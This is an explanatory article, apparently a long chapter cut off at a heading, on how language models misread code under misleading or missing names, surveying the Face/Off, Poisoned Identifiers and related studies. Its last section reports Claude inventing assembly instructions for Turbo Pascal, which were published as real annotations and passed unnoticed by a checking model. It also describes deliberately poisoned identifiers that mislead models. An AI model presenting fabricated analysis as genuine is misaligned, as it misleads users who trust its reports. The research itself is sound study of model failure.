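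Claude's arithmetic error is harder to spot. If the remainder is 1, the original keeps only the binary digits that the input n shares with the constant, then multiplies the result by n + 3. Claude claimed that this simplifies to n × (n + 3). For the input 5, both formulas give 40. For 65, the original gives 68 and Claude's gives 4,420, because the constant lacks the binary digit worth 64. Tkachenko and colleagues called Claude's version elegant and left open whether it behaved like the original, but the results for 65 show that it does not.

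Their examples are more useful than their counts of how many models made each error. They list OpenAI's o3-mini among the models that misjudged the always-true test, although they also write that it recognised the test correctly. They tested only one function, which is too little to show how common these errors are in real software. Still, when they combined all the obfuscation methods, none of the five models recovered the function, even with expert hints.

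### Error rates in 2026

It is hard to say how often today's models describe a compiled program wrongly. *BinXSight*, a November 2026 paper on summarising whole programs, scores each summary by its similarity to a reference text, which does not measure how often the summaries are wrong. A summary that says "encrypts" where the reference says "decrypts" may differ from it by only one word.

*Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic scores agree with human experts. Three reverse engineers rated 1,233 model outputs, including function names, summaries and rewritten code. The usual automatic measures had an average correlation of 35% with the experts' ratings, while language models acting as judges reached 63%.

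Research on turning compiled programs back into source code has a similar problem. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 53 measures in just over 20 papers. They warn that a model can produce readable, syntactically perfect code that behaves slightly differently from the original program. For heavily obfuscated programs, *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) gives the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a score of 63% for preserving the program's meaning, ahead of two specialised models at 58% and 55%. This is also a similarity score, not the percentage of programs recovered correctly.

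*Faultless* (September 2026) gives the nearest thing to a current error rate by testing whether recovered code is equivalent to the code it should match. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed the more lenient of two tests for 72 to 79% of functions and the stricter one for 46 to 57%. The stricter test also requires the model to separate functions that the compiler had merged into others, which a useful description might not need to do. Newer models may well do better. When GPT-5.5 received feedback about its mistakes, it often copied the decompiled code too closely, sometimes bringing back the placeholder names it was supposed to replace.

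## The Face/Off experiment: the same code under misleading names

When Pearce and colleagues removed the names from a program, Codex had less information to work with. A false name could do more harm than a missing one, because it suggests a particular wrong answer. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared false and missing names in ordinary source code. Their experiment, Face/Off, changes a program's identifiers without changing its behavior.

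They renamed only identifiers that the code itself defines and checked that the rest of the code stayed the same. Each program appeared under its original names and in three renamed versions. One version used similar words, which Shen and colleagues found with the help of CodeBERT, a small language model for code. Another used placeholders. The most misleading version took its names from an unrelated program, the donor. The function got the donor's function name, the first parameter got the name of the donor's first parameter, and so on. Here is what this might do to the `average` function, which really returns a median:

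| Naming | Function | Parameter | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | `average` | `numbers` | `ordered`, `middle` |
| similar | `mean` | `values` | `arranged`, `center` |
| placeholders | `func0` | `para0` | `var0`, `var1` |
| donor's names | `count_words` | `text` | `words`, `total` |

With the donor's names, the code appears to count the words in a text, but it still sorts a list and returns the middle item. Shen and colleagues picked donors at random and did not check that each donor's purpose was very different from that of the original code, so a few of the false names may have been nearly right.

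### The scores

In the matching task, a model sees a program and a short description and decides whether they belong together. Half the descriptions are right and half come from other programs, so guessing would score 50%. In the summary task, the model writes a one-sentence description, and a formula called ROUGE-L compares its wording with the developers' own description on a scale from 0 to 100. In the completion task, the model is given the beginning of a function and writes the rest, which is tested to see whether it works. The matching and summary tasks used 600 functions from open-source projects. The completion task used HumanEval, a set of small programming problems.

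| Task and model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (% correct): GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Matching: Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Matching: DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Matching: GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Summary (ROUGE-L): GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.8 | 14.1 | 15.0 | 12.8 |
| Summary: Llama 3 70B | 17.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
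| Summary: DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.9 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 14.6 |
| Summary: GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion (% working): GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Completion: Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| Completion: DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| Completion: GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

The donor's names produced the lowest score in every row. Placeholders did less damage, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed slightly more functions with them than with the real names. (GPT-3.5-turbo's matching score for placeholders is uncertain, because another table in the study puts it at 71.5%.)

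Most of the errors in the matching task were rejections of correct descriptions. Under the donor's names, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only 15% of the correct descriptions, though it still rejected 99% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 also made the opposite mistake, accepting 18% of the wrong descriptions, compared with none under the original names.

Shen and colleagues also tested search, where a system ranks programs by how well they fit a description. The system scores 1 point if it ranks the correct program first, half a point if second, a third if third, and so on. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3 averaged 0.91 with the original names and 0.47 with the donor's.

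### Shared words in names and descriptions

The summary scores are harder to interpret than the matching scores. A programmer who calls a function `get_vid_from_url` will probably reuse "get", "vid" and "url" when describing it. A model that has never seen that name may write an equally correct summary in different words and get a lower score.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, measured this overlap on a filtered version of the same collection of code. Models scored higher when more of the human description's words also occurred in the code, and the overlap came largely from function names. Haldar and Hockenmaier then altered the code in several ways. Their scores use BLEU, another measure of shared wording:

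| What the model saw | CodeT5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| original code | 17.7 | 19.2 | 22.4 |
| function name scrambled | 11.6 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| another function's name | 11.3 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| keywords and operators removed | 14.0 | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| only the function's first line | 13.9 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

CodeT5, a small model trained for such tasks, scored higher when given only the first line than when given the complete code with a scrambled function name. The much larger Llama 2 lost about one point when the function had a false name and four when the body was missing, so it relied substantially on the code itself.

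In LeadDev's *AI models can’t understand code. Does that matter?* (2024), an article for software developers, Julia Hockenmaier said the study's results indicate that "these models don't really understand the underlying logic of the code". The scores don't support a claim that strong, because they measure wording and because the models depended on function names to very different degrees. Haldar and Hockenmaier also left out GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, partly because its training data probably included the test code.

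Shen and colleagues shuffled all the words and symbols of each program into a random order, so that it no longer worked, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo for a summary. These summaries got a wording score of 15.0, the same as summaries of intact programs with placeholder names. For this score, a jumble that keeps the right topic words is apparently as useful as working code without them. The summary rows in the Face/Off table are therefore weak evidence that the summaries became false.

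### Do the answers move toward the donor?

A low score could also mean that strange names simply throw a model off. To find out whether false names steer it toward a particular wrong answer, Shen and colleagues showed each model a program with two descriptions, the program's own and the donor's, and asked it to choose. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Donor's names |
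|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

The three models other than GPT-3.5-turbo did almost as well with placeholders as with the real names, so the code alone evidently held enough information to pick the right description. But when the same code had the donor's names, these three models chose the donor's description for 21 to 27% of the programs, and GPT-3.5-turbo was right little more than half the time. This is the study's best evidence that names can cause false claims about a program's purpose, because the three models went wrong on programs they could nearly always identify with placeholders.

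The written summaries also shifted toward the donor's meaning, but by less. On average, summaries of the renamed programs were more similar to the donor's description than to a random third program's, though they were still closest to the correct description.

In one completion, GPT-3.5-turbo switched completely from the original function's task to the one suggested by the misleading names. The original function computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of some numbers from their mean. GPT-3.5-turbo finished it correctly with the original names and with placeholders. Under the donor's names, the function was called `even_odd_count`, and its first line still calculated the mean but stored it in a variable called `even_count`. Although that line made no sense as a count of even numbers, GPT-3.5-turbo followed the name. It overwrote the variable with a count of the even numbers,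 counted the odd ones and returned the difference. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, this version returns 0 instead of the correct result, 1.

### Which names matter, and attempts at a cure

Shen and colleagues changed one identifier at a time and found that the function's name mattered most. Summaries scored 16.8 on average when the function's name was replaced, 18.5 when a parameter's was, and 19.0 when a local variable's was. The number of occurrences can't explain the difference, because the function's name appears only about once per program, while the average parameter appears more than three times. A function's name often states its purpose, so it is natural to rely on it. But it is also the name most likely to share words with the developers' description, so the wording score probably exaggerates the gap.

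The names of library functions matter too. The main experiment left them unchanged, much as the nameless programs in Pearce and colleagues' test still contained `remove`. In an extra test, Shen and colleagues replaced these names with placeholders too, with a line at the top linking each placeholder to the real function. Matching by GPT-4o-mini dropped from 79.3% to 75.5%, even after they allowed for the added lines.

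Shen and colleagues tried two ways of making models less dependent on names. With the larger models, they changed the prompt. In some prompts they included examples of renamed programs with correct summaries. In others they warned the model that the names might have changed and told it to replace them all with placeholders before answering. These prompts improved the summaries of misleadingly named code in several cases, but never made them as good as the summaries of the original code. Even with the best prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored lower on misleadingly named code than on code with placeholders. If they had replaced every name and ignored the misleading ones, they should have done equally well on both.

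The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models, meaning they trained them further on examples of a task. Training CodeT5 on programs with placeholders instead of ordinary programs raised its summary score under the donor's names from 11.7 to 15.0, but lowered its score on normal code from 22.6 to 20.9. Training on an equal mix of the two kept the score on normal code, but raised the score under the donor's names only to 12.3. So a model can learn to rely less on names, but the larger improvement came with worse summaries of ordinary code, where names help.

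### When the answer is visible nearby

Names made little difference in a separate test about data types. A type says what kind of value a variable holds, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. Shen and colleagues selected 317 variables whose type was clear from the code around them. If a line sets `x` to `[]`, for example, `x` is a list whatever its name. They changed only that variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a name that normally goes with a different type:

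| Model | Original (% correct) | Placeholder | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6 | 79.5 | 84.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5 | 88.3 | 89.0 |

None of the differences from the original names was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini even did better with misleading names than with placeholders.

Shen and colleagues conclude that names have less influence when the answer is available locally. This seems plausible, since the purpose of a whole function is rarely visible in a single line. But unlike the main experiment, this test renamed only one variable, and renaming a single local variable had little effect on summaries either. A stricter comparison would have replaced all the names in both tests.

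### Is it wrong to rely on names?

Most programmers try to choose accurate names, so a model that ignored them would lose useful information. Shen and colleagues regard the use of names as expected and often beneficial, and they do not recommend stripping names from code as a general safeguard. Names from a random donor are also far more misleading than most bad names in real software, so the experiment can't measure how often this kind of error happens in practice.

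People rely on names too. Shen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Schankin and colleagues in which descriptive names helped programmers find some kinds of defects faster. They also cite Susan Wiedenbeck's 1991 research, which showed that misleading beacons can give programmers a false first impression of a program. Nancy Pennington's 1987 work suggests that experts also use the order in which a program's steps run to understand it.

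Shen and colleagues answer that using a name as a first clue is fine, and that the mistake is failing to revise the conclusion when the code contradicts it. That standard is reasonable, but Face/Off had no human participants, so it cannot show that people meet the standard more often than models do. In Avidan and Feitelson's small experiment, two professional developers never revised their conclusions.

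Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested more people on a different task. They asked 50 computer science undergraduates to work out what short functions return for a given input. The students got 40.5% right with the original variable names and 38.0% with misleading ones, but the misleading names added roughly a minute per question to an average of 140 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the Stroop effect, where people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. The students may have been less exposed to false expectations than the models in Face/Off, because they were asked to trace one input and never asked what the function was for. Even the original versions used the neutral function name `myFunct`, so they also lacked the most informative identifier.

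*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* used the same functions to test seven small models. The two best models' accuracy hardly changed when the names became meaningless, but misleading names cut it from 63.8% to 51.8% and from 45.0% to 34.2%. These losses of 11 or 12 points are much larger than the students' 2.4-point loss. The most experienced students improved, from 40.5% to 55.6%, while only one model did, from 9.4% to 13.4%. The students' percentages fit 17 correct answers out of 42 and 15 out of 27, so a handful of answers could have produced much of the rise, and these "experts" were still undergraduates.

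### Tests on newer models

The four large models in the main Face/Off tables all date from 2024 or earlier. Most of the evidence on newer models concerns missing names rather than misleading ones, or a task other than explaining code.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, removed the names from classes, which are groups of related functions and data, and asked four models for summaries. GPT-4o rated each summary against a reference description. The scores for its own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while those for DeepSeek V3's fell only from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game when it had its original names, but without them it described updates to a grid line by line. For solutions to programming contests, where most variables already have one- or two-letter names, the scores changed by less than six points.

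Le and colleagues tested misleading names only by asking models to predict a program's output. On the classes, the accuracy of Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from 2025, dropped from 92.6% to 83.7%, but DeepSeek V3's fell by only about one point. On the contest programs, misleading names often lowered accuracy less than placeholders did. GPT-4o got 82.9% right with the original names, 82.3% with misleading ones and 75.5% with placeholders. The Face/Off finding that misleading names are always worst therefore doesn't hold for every task.

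In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the models new inputs for the same programs. GPT-4o answered with the output for the old input 13 times when the contest programs had their original names, but only twice when the names were misleading. The original names seem to have triggered remembered answers, which may be why familiar names can matter even when a model only has to follow the steps.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested how well more recent models predict the outputs of small Python functions. They replaced the names in the functions with random ones common in popular Python projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy barely changed, from 99.2% to 98.4%, and GPT-5 Nano's fell from 97.2% to 93.9%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 75.8%, but it also fell to about 80% when they kept the names and changed the inputs, and to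 76% when they kept the original functions and inputs but added instructions to the prompt. Names can't explain those two losses. GPT-5.2 may have done so well at first because it was familiar with the test in its published form.

Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that a strong model can follow a program's steps almost perfectly under irrelevant names, but not that it would describe the program's purpose correctly. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, kept plausible but wrong names in code it reconstructed.

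### Better explanations without names

In *Obfuscation Improves AI Code Comprehension?!*, Attila Magyar directly tested code explanations by models from mid-2025. The experiment used five programs that do familiar jobs in deliberately roundabout ways, so that a model could not just recite a textbook explanation. One looks for twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by two. Each model explained every program ten times with descriptive names, ten times with single-letter names, and ten times with descriptive names and a warning not to trust them.

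Replacing descriptive names with single letters sometimes led to better explanations. Without its step-by-step reasoning mode, Claude Opus 4 often reported bugs in two correct programs, the twin-prime program and HighLife, a variant of the Game of Life simulation. Its accuracy on both improved dramatically with single letters. In a statistical program, all the models that ran without reasoning suspected errors in correct formulas, and their accuracy also recovered with single letters.

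Magyar's explanation is that models analyse code more thoroughly when they have no names to rely on. Alternatively, a descriptive name may prompt the model to recall the textbook version and mistake every departure from it for a bug. In the twin-prime test, every model recognised what the code was for. The error was an invented fault, whereas the errors in Face/Off were false claims about the code's purpose.

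The results went the other way for a program that approximates π, where models without reasoning did better with descriptive names. DeepSeek V3 did much worse without them. Magyar noticed that its apparently correct explanations were vague about a multiplication by four, a step that other models often missed. It had probably relied on the function's name without fully working through the calculation. Models that reasoned first improved with single letters, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made no mistakes on any version of any program. The warning about names sometimes helped, but it could also lead models to report more nonexistent bugs. Magyar marked most answers by checking a one-sentence summary for certain phrases, so the marking may have missed errors elsewhere in the explanations.

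### One word removed from a regression program

Andrew Schulman ran an even smaller test around New Year 2025 and described it on the website of Software Litigation Consulting. The test program fits curves to data, a technique called regression. It tries four kinds of curve (linear, logarithmic, exponential and power) and picks the one that fits best. Given some numbers and their square roots, it returned the formula x to the power of about 0.5. Schulman compiled the program into assembly language and gave the listing to Google's Gemini.

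The file's name still contained "regression", and function names such as `do_linear` and `do_log` also remained. Gemini correctly described a program for "linear and non-linear regression analysis". Schulman then removed every "regression", shortened "regress" to "do_regr" in the other names, and uploaded the listing again. This time Gemini described a program for linear regression. It said that `do_log` does "log calculations" and `do_pow` "calculates powers", as if these were separate arithmetic operations. Its answer was somewhat inconsistent, because it also said that one function decides which regression to use, which would be unnecessary in a program with only one kind.

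The second description is less wrong than it first appears. Gemini called the program a linear regression model with options for transforming the data, and programmers often fit power curves by taking logarithms and then fitting a straight line. But the description leaves out the program's purpose, which is to compare four kinds of curve and find the best one.

Anthropic's Claude got the same altered listing and correctly described all four kinds of regression and the comparison between them. When Schulman asked how it knew, Claude cited the remaining function names, variables such as `sumx2`, text that the program prints, and a part of the code that tries each kind of curve and keeps the best. Schulman reports only one answer from each model to the altered file, so the difference between Gemini and Claude could be due to chance.

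## Claude Opus 4.6 and false names in obfuscated JavaScript

In the Face/Off experiment, false names often led models to misjudge what a program was for. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, an April 2026 case study by Luis Guzmán Lorenzo, describes a different mistake. It found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept false names from obfuscated JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, even though it described the code correctly.

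The main part of the study consisted of 192 runs under 50 conditions, some of which were not about names. Each run was a single request, and the model had no memory of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 183 of the requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, answered the other nine.

### A correct comment beside a false name

Most of the tests used a program of about 130 lines that draws a network of linked points. It works like a small physics simulation in which all the points push each other apart, springs pull linked points together, and damping slows everything down until the picture settles. Guzmán Lorenzo gave about ten things in the program false names, such as `attraction` for the strength of the repulsion and `amplification` for the damping.

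Guzmán Lorenzo then obfuscated the program. The obfuscator scrambled the order of the steps and moved the names into an encoded list, called a string table. In base64, a common encoding, `attraction` becomes `YXR0cmFjdGlvbg==`. Anyone can reverse this encoding, and the program has to do so itself whenever it runs. Decoding the table therefore recovers exactly the names the program had before obfuscation, but nothing in the table shows that those names were already false.

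Claude's task was to turn the obfuscated JavaScript back into readable code. In its version, a setting called `attraction` had the comment "Repulsion force strength". The force pushes points apart, as the comment says, so the name is wrong. The name `amplification` is also wrong. The program multiplies each point's speed by this setting, which is 0.92, at every step, so without other forces a point would have only 43% of its speed left after ten steps.

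Someone who read the comments carefully would understand the program. But a user who wanted the points closer together might raise `attraction`, which would push them further apart. This mistake would be even easier to make if a colleague had copied the code without its comments.

Guzmán Lorenzo scored 17 outputs that contained a false name and found a correct description of the operation in 15 of them. Vague comments such as "force parameter" did not count. The paper describes these 17 as all the applicable runs, but its tables list more than 17 runs in which a false name survived in the physics program. The count may cover only the first five repeats and a later test of 12 runs, which add up to 17.

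### Checking the names or starting afresh

Claude did correct false names in unobfuscated code. In one program, it used the plus and minus signs in the formulas to determine that the names meant the opposite of what the code did. In another, Guzmán Lorenzo had swapped the names of points and links with each other, and Claude identified which was which from the data each object held.

These were single trials in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whereas the 192 runs used plain requests without tools. The tool alone can't explain the difference, because Claude also kept all the false names in a Claude Code trial with the obfuscated program. Readable code didn't guarantee correction either. A second copy of Claude, asked to check the restored program, left at least one false name in each of three attempts.

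Telling Claude to check the names did not keep the false ones out of its code. Guzmán Lorenzo tried four prompts, three times each. One only asked Claude to deobfuscate the program. The others also told it to verify the names, to verify that each name "matches the math", or to cross-check every name against the algorithm because someone might have planted false ones. Both `attraction` and `amplification` appeared in the code in all 12 runs. The paper gives 12 out of 12 as the failure rate of instructions to verify, but only nine of the runs included such an instruction. Claude spent longer on the prompts that asked for verification, 52.6 seconds compared with 36.6, so it did not simply ignore the instructions.

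Changing the task worked much better. The next table shows in how many of five runs each word appeared in Claude's code:

| Request | `attraction` (false) | `repulsion` (correct) | `amplification` (false) | `damping` (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deobfuscate | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| rewrite with correct names | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| write a fresh implementation | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Claude must have read the file in the last condition rather than written a standard program from memory, because all five fresh versions contained the original's four formulas and its unusual settings, such as 4000 for the repulsion and 0.0003 for a weak pull toward the centre. The request for a fresh version mentioned the program's subject, which may have hinted at the right vocabulary.

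The table's counts come from a crude script that searched for the words anywhere in a block of code, including comments. This is probably why `damping` appears in all five ordinary deobfuscations, although a later check in the same paper found correct names in none of them. The script would also have counted the false name as kept if Claude had renamed the setting to `repulsion` and added the comment "formerly attraction". And "attraction" can be correct in this program, because the springs do attract, so the one fresh version that contained the word may have used it correctly.

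Guzmán Lorenzo repeated the main tests on a second program, which uses the A* algorithm to find a route across a grid. For each square, A* records the cost of getting there, g, and adds an estimate of the remaining cost to get a total, f. If g is 5 and the estimate is 3, f is 8. A* explores the square with the lowest f next.

In the altered program, the names `gScore` and `fScore` were swapped, the estimate was named `penalty`, and neighbouring squares were named `ancestors`. False names remained in all five ordinary deobfuscations but in none of the five fresh versions.

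### Faithful recovery or unused knowledge

Guzmán Lorenzo suggests two ways to read these results. Claude may have been recovering the file faithfully, since the setting was called `attraction` before obfuscation. Or it may have failed to apply what it knew, since it could name the force correctly in a comment but did not do so in the code.

Researchers who test deobfuscation usually reward recovering the original names. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on Java programs whose names an obfuscator had replaced with meaningless ones. In one example, the model Qwen correctly restored the name `isReadable` for a function that had become `g`, but wrote `getResource` where the programmer had written `getURL`. `getResource` is a sensible name, but exact-match scoring counts it as a miss. Even under the best conditions, the models recovered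 only 16.42% of names exactly. The same scoring would accept `attraction` as correct and mark `repulsion` as a mistake.

Claude kept absurd names as readily as plausible ones, as it should have if it was recovering names faithfully. When Guzmán Lorenzo used `combustion` for repulsion and `communication` for damping, Claude kept the false names in all five runs. It did so just as often when every setting had an unrelated name, and when the estimate in A* was named `invoice`. Simple carelessness explains this poorly, because even a careless reader should notice `combustion` more easily than `attraction`.

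A test with heavier obfuscation also fits faithful recovery. The obfuscator split longer pieces of text into fragments, which made some names harder to reassemble. `amplification` disappeared from all six outputs, while `attraction` appeared in all six. Claude may have kept the names it could easily read and invented its own for the rest.

Claude did not keep every false name it could read. When all the false names came from engineering, such as `inductance` for repulsion, it replaced them in all five runs. It kept the finance word `yield` as the name for repulsion in three of five runs. Among names from game development, it kept `velocity` in six of eight runs and `acceleration` in none.

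Guzmán Lorenzo suspects that Claude judges the names as a set and discards them if the set clearly belongs to another subject. That would explain why Claude kept a jumble of unrelated words but replaced the engineering terms. The explanation fits the finance names less well, because they also formed a coherent set.

Asking Claude to rewrite the program with correct names is the best test of the two readings. If Claude had kept the false names only to be faithful to the file, it should have dropped them when told to. But `attraction` remained in four of the five outputs and `amplification` in three, alongside the correct words. This suggests Claude was failing to apply its knowledge, unless the leftover words were only in comments that recorded the old names.

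The instructions to verify are weaker evidence, because Claude could have checked a name against the formula, found a mismatch, and written a truthful comment beside the name without changing it. The success of the fresh implementations fits both readings, because a new program has no old names to preserve and Claude has to choose every name itself.

Experiments with factual questions show that a clear instruction can determine whether a model relies on a document or on its own knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions, each paired with a document containing a false statement, such as the wrong director for a film. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to use only the document, it gave the false answer every time. When the prompt told it to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors, it gave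 the false answer 7.6% of the time. With the second instruction, DeepSeek V3 still gave the false answer 70.8% of the time.

Those prompts specified which source the models should follow. The instructions to verify names required Claude to compare the string table with the formulas, but apparently didn't specify what to do if the two conflicted. A prompt such as "where a name and the formula conflict, rename the variable" would be a fairer test of whether explicit instructions fail.

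Plausible false text can also override an instruction. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), GPT-5.2 had to answer questions from its own knowledge with a passage in its prompt. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Claude behaved differently, keeping `combustion` as often as `attraction`. Its correct comments also suggest that the false names had not misled it.

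There is some independent evidence that models fail to use knowledge they have. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output that they can correct when the same errors come from someone else. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The finding is only loosely comparable to the case of the false names, which came from the file and not from Claude.

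Faithful recovery seems the better explanation of what Claude did when asked only to deobfuscate, but it is a weaker explanation for the runs in which it was asked for correct names. Guzmán Lorenzo proposes giving the model two string tables, one with correct names and one with false names, so that it has to choose. Asking for a list of the names in the file, with a suggested replacement beside each one, would also be useful. A model that was only recovering names faithfully should have no trouble producing this list, which would give the user both the original names and the correct ones.

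### One author and two familiar programs

Guzmán Lorenzo designed, ran and scored the tests alone, without registering predictions in advance, and knew which names were false when scoring the 17 outputs. No second person has checked those judgements, although the raw outputs are public. Haiku 4.5 partly checked the automatic word search by examining 20 outputs. It agreed with the search on 17 and found an `attraction` that the search had missed in each of the other three.

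Most conditions had only three to six runs. The main result was stable, including in five runs at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model's answers much less random. But repeated runs on one program are weak evidence about other programs. Both programs are textbook examples whose correct names, such as `repulsion` and `heuristic`, are standard vocabulary, so Claude may have remembered these names from similar code rather than working them out from the formulas. For an unfamiliar program, asking for a fresh implementation might help much less.

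The findings also concern essentially one model. Haiku 4.5 kept `attraction` in all three of its runs on the physics program, but it is from the same family. The study did not test GPT-4o, Gemini or any open model.

No replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. In the nearest comparison, Shen and colleagues added a warning about changed names to some of their prompts, and it helped only partly. They scored summaries, not rewritten code, so their test can't show whether other models would also write a false name beside a correct comment.

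## Claude's invented disassembly of Turbo Pascal, 2026

In March 2026, Claude explained an old program using assembly instructions that the program does not contain. Claude made these instructions up, whereas the false names that Claude Opus 4.6 left in the physics program came from the file it was reading. Neither a second model nor the developer who had asked for the explanation noticed that the instructions were invented.

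The developer was Simon Willison, who had tried out GPT-3's explanations in 2022. The program was Turbo Pascal 3.02A, which Borland sold to Pascal programmers in the 1980s. It combines a text editor and a compiler in a single file of 39,731 bytes. In a 2011 blog post, *Things That Turbo Pascal is Smaller Than*, the video game designer James Hague listed modern things that take up more space, including the Mac's `touch` command, which does little more than change the date on a file and needed 44,016 bytes.

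### Four prompts and a correction

Hague's list gave Willison the idea of asking Claude to take the program apart. *Turbo Pascal 3.02A, deconstructed* (Willison, 2026) gives the four prompts he typed into an ordinary chat. He told Claude to read Hague's post, then find a copy of the program online, then explore a copy he attached. In the last prompt, he asked for an interactive page that would divide the whole program into labelled segments, show the assembly code, and turn that into readable code "with extensive annotations".

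Claude produced a colourful map of 17 segments, with names such as "Keyboard Input Handler", "x86 Code Generator" and "Full-Screen Text Editor". Willison thought it had done a great job. He gave Claude's working files to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, to check for obvious hallucinations, and it found none. That was enough for him on a project with such low stakes, and he published the page on 20 March.

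Four days later Willison added a correction under the heading "Turns out it's hallucinated slop". A Hacker News user, rep_lodsb, who could read assembly language, had found that some of the code was not in the program. The page, *TURBO.COM*, is still online with a warning that its annotations contain "invented details". In his catalogue entry for *TURBO.COM* (2026), he still offers "detailed hex dumps with annotated disassembly", without the warning.

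### Two routines from the code generator

The main evidence concerns the segment that Claude labelled as the code generator, the part of a compiler that writes machine code for the user's program. Claude showed two short routines there. `EmitByte` adds one byte to the output, and `EmitCall` uses `EmitByte` to write a call instruction, which makes the processor run another routine and then return.

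A processor keeps the values it is working on in registers, which have names such as AX, BX and DI. AL is the lower half of AX. The addresses on the left of the table are hexadecimal, and the difference between one address and the next is the number of bytes Claude's listing allows for an instruction. The last column gives the number of bytes the instruction actually takes.

| Address | Claude's instruction | What it would do | Room (bytes) | Needed (bytes) |
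|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | `push ax` | save AX | 1 | 1 |
| 2101 | `mov di, [code_ptr]` | load the output position into DI | 3 | 4 |
| 2104 | `stosb` | write AL at that position and advance DI | 1 | 1 |
| 2105 | `mov [code_ptr], di` | store the new position | 3 | 4 |
| 2108 | `pop ax` | restore AX | 1 | 1 |
| 2109 | `ret` | end `EmitByte` | 7 | 1 |
| 2110 | `mov al, 0E8h` | put E8, the code for a call, into AL | 2 | 2 |
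| 2112 | `call EmitByte` | write E8 to the output | 3 | 3 |
| 2115 | `sub bx, [code_ptr]` | start computing the distance to the target | 3 | 4 |
| 2118 | `sub bx, 2` | allow for the two bytes still to come | 2 | 3 |
| 211A | `xchg ax, bx` | move the distance into AX | 1 | 1 |
| 211B | `call EmitWord` | write the distance to the output | 3 | 3 |
| 211E | `ret` | end `EmitCall` | | 1 |

rep_lodsb first noticed that `EmitByte` saves and restores AX even though none of the three instructions in between changes it. This would be strange in a program famous for its small size, and rep_lodsb wrote that no competent assembly programmer would do it. On its own, this waste proves little, since real programs contain some too.

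### One instruction, byte by byte

The second clue is the instruction at 2101, which gets three bytes and needs four. The processor's designers fixed how it encodes each instruction, so anyone can check this in a reference table such as *8086/8088 Instruction Encoding*. The location of `code_ptr` is unknown, because Claude invented the name. But Dornier (2020), in *TURBO PASCAL version 3.01 A source code*, comments on a closely related version of the program line by line, and there the pointer into the output is at address 05A6. With that address, the instruction would look like this:

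| Byte | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `8B` | copy a two-byte value into a register |
| `3E` | the register is DI, and the value is in memory at the address that follows |
| `A6` | lower half of the address |
| `05` | upper half of the address |

The second byte, `3E`, is 00 111 110 in binary. The middle group, 111, stands for DI. The outer groups, 00 and 110, together mean that a two-byte address comes next. The instruction therefore cannot be shorter than four bytes, wherever the variable is. Three bytes would have been right for AX, because the processor has a special short form for loading that register, but DI has no such form.

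If the instruction starts at 2101 and takes up four bytes, the next one starts at 2105, but Claude put it at 2104. Three more of the 13 instructions have one byte too few.

The step from 2109 to 2110 is also odd. In decimal, 2110 comes right after 2109, but in hexadecimal the next address is 210A and 2110 is seven bytes after 2109. Claude's later address 211A can only be hexadecimal, so Claude seems to have slipped into decimal halfway through. A disassembler calculates each address by adding up the lengths of the instructions and would not make these errors, so Claude must have written at least the addresses itself.

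### A search for two bytes

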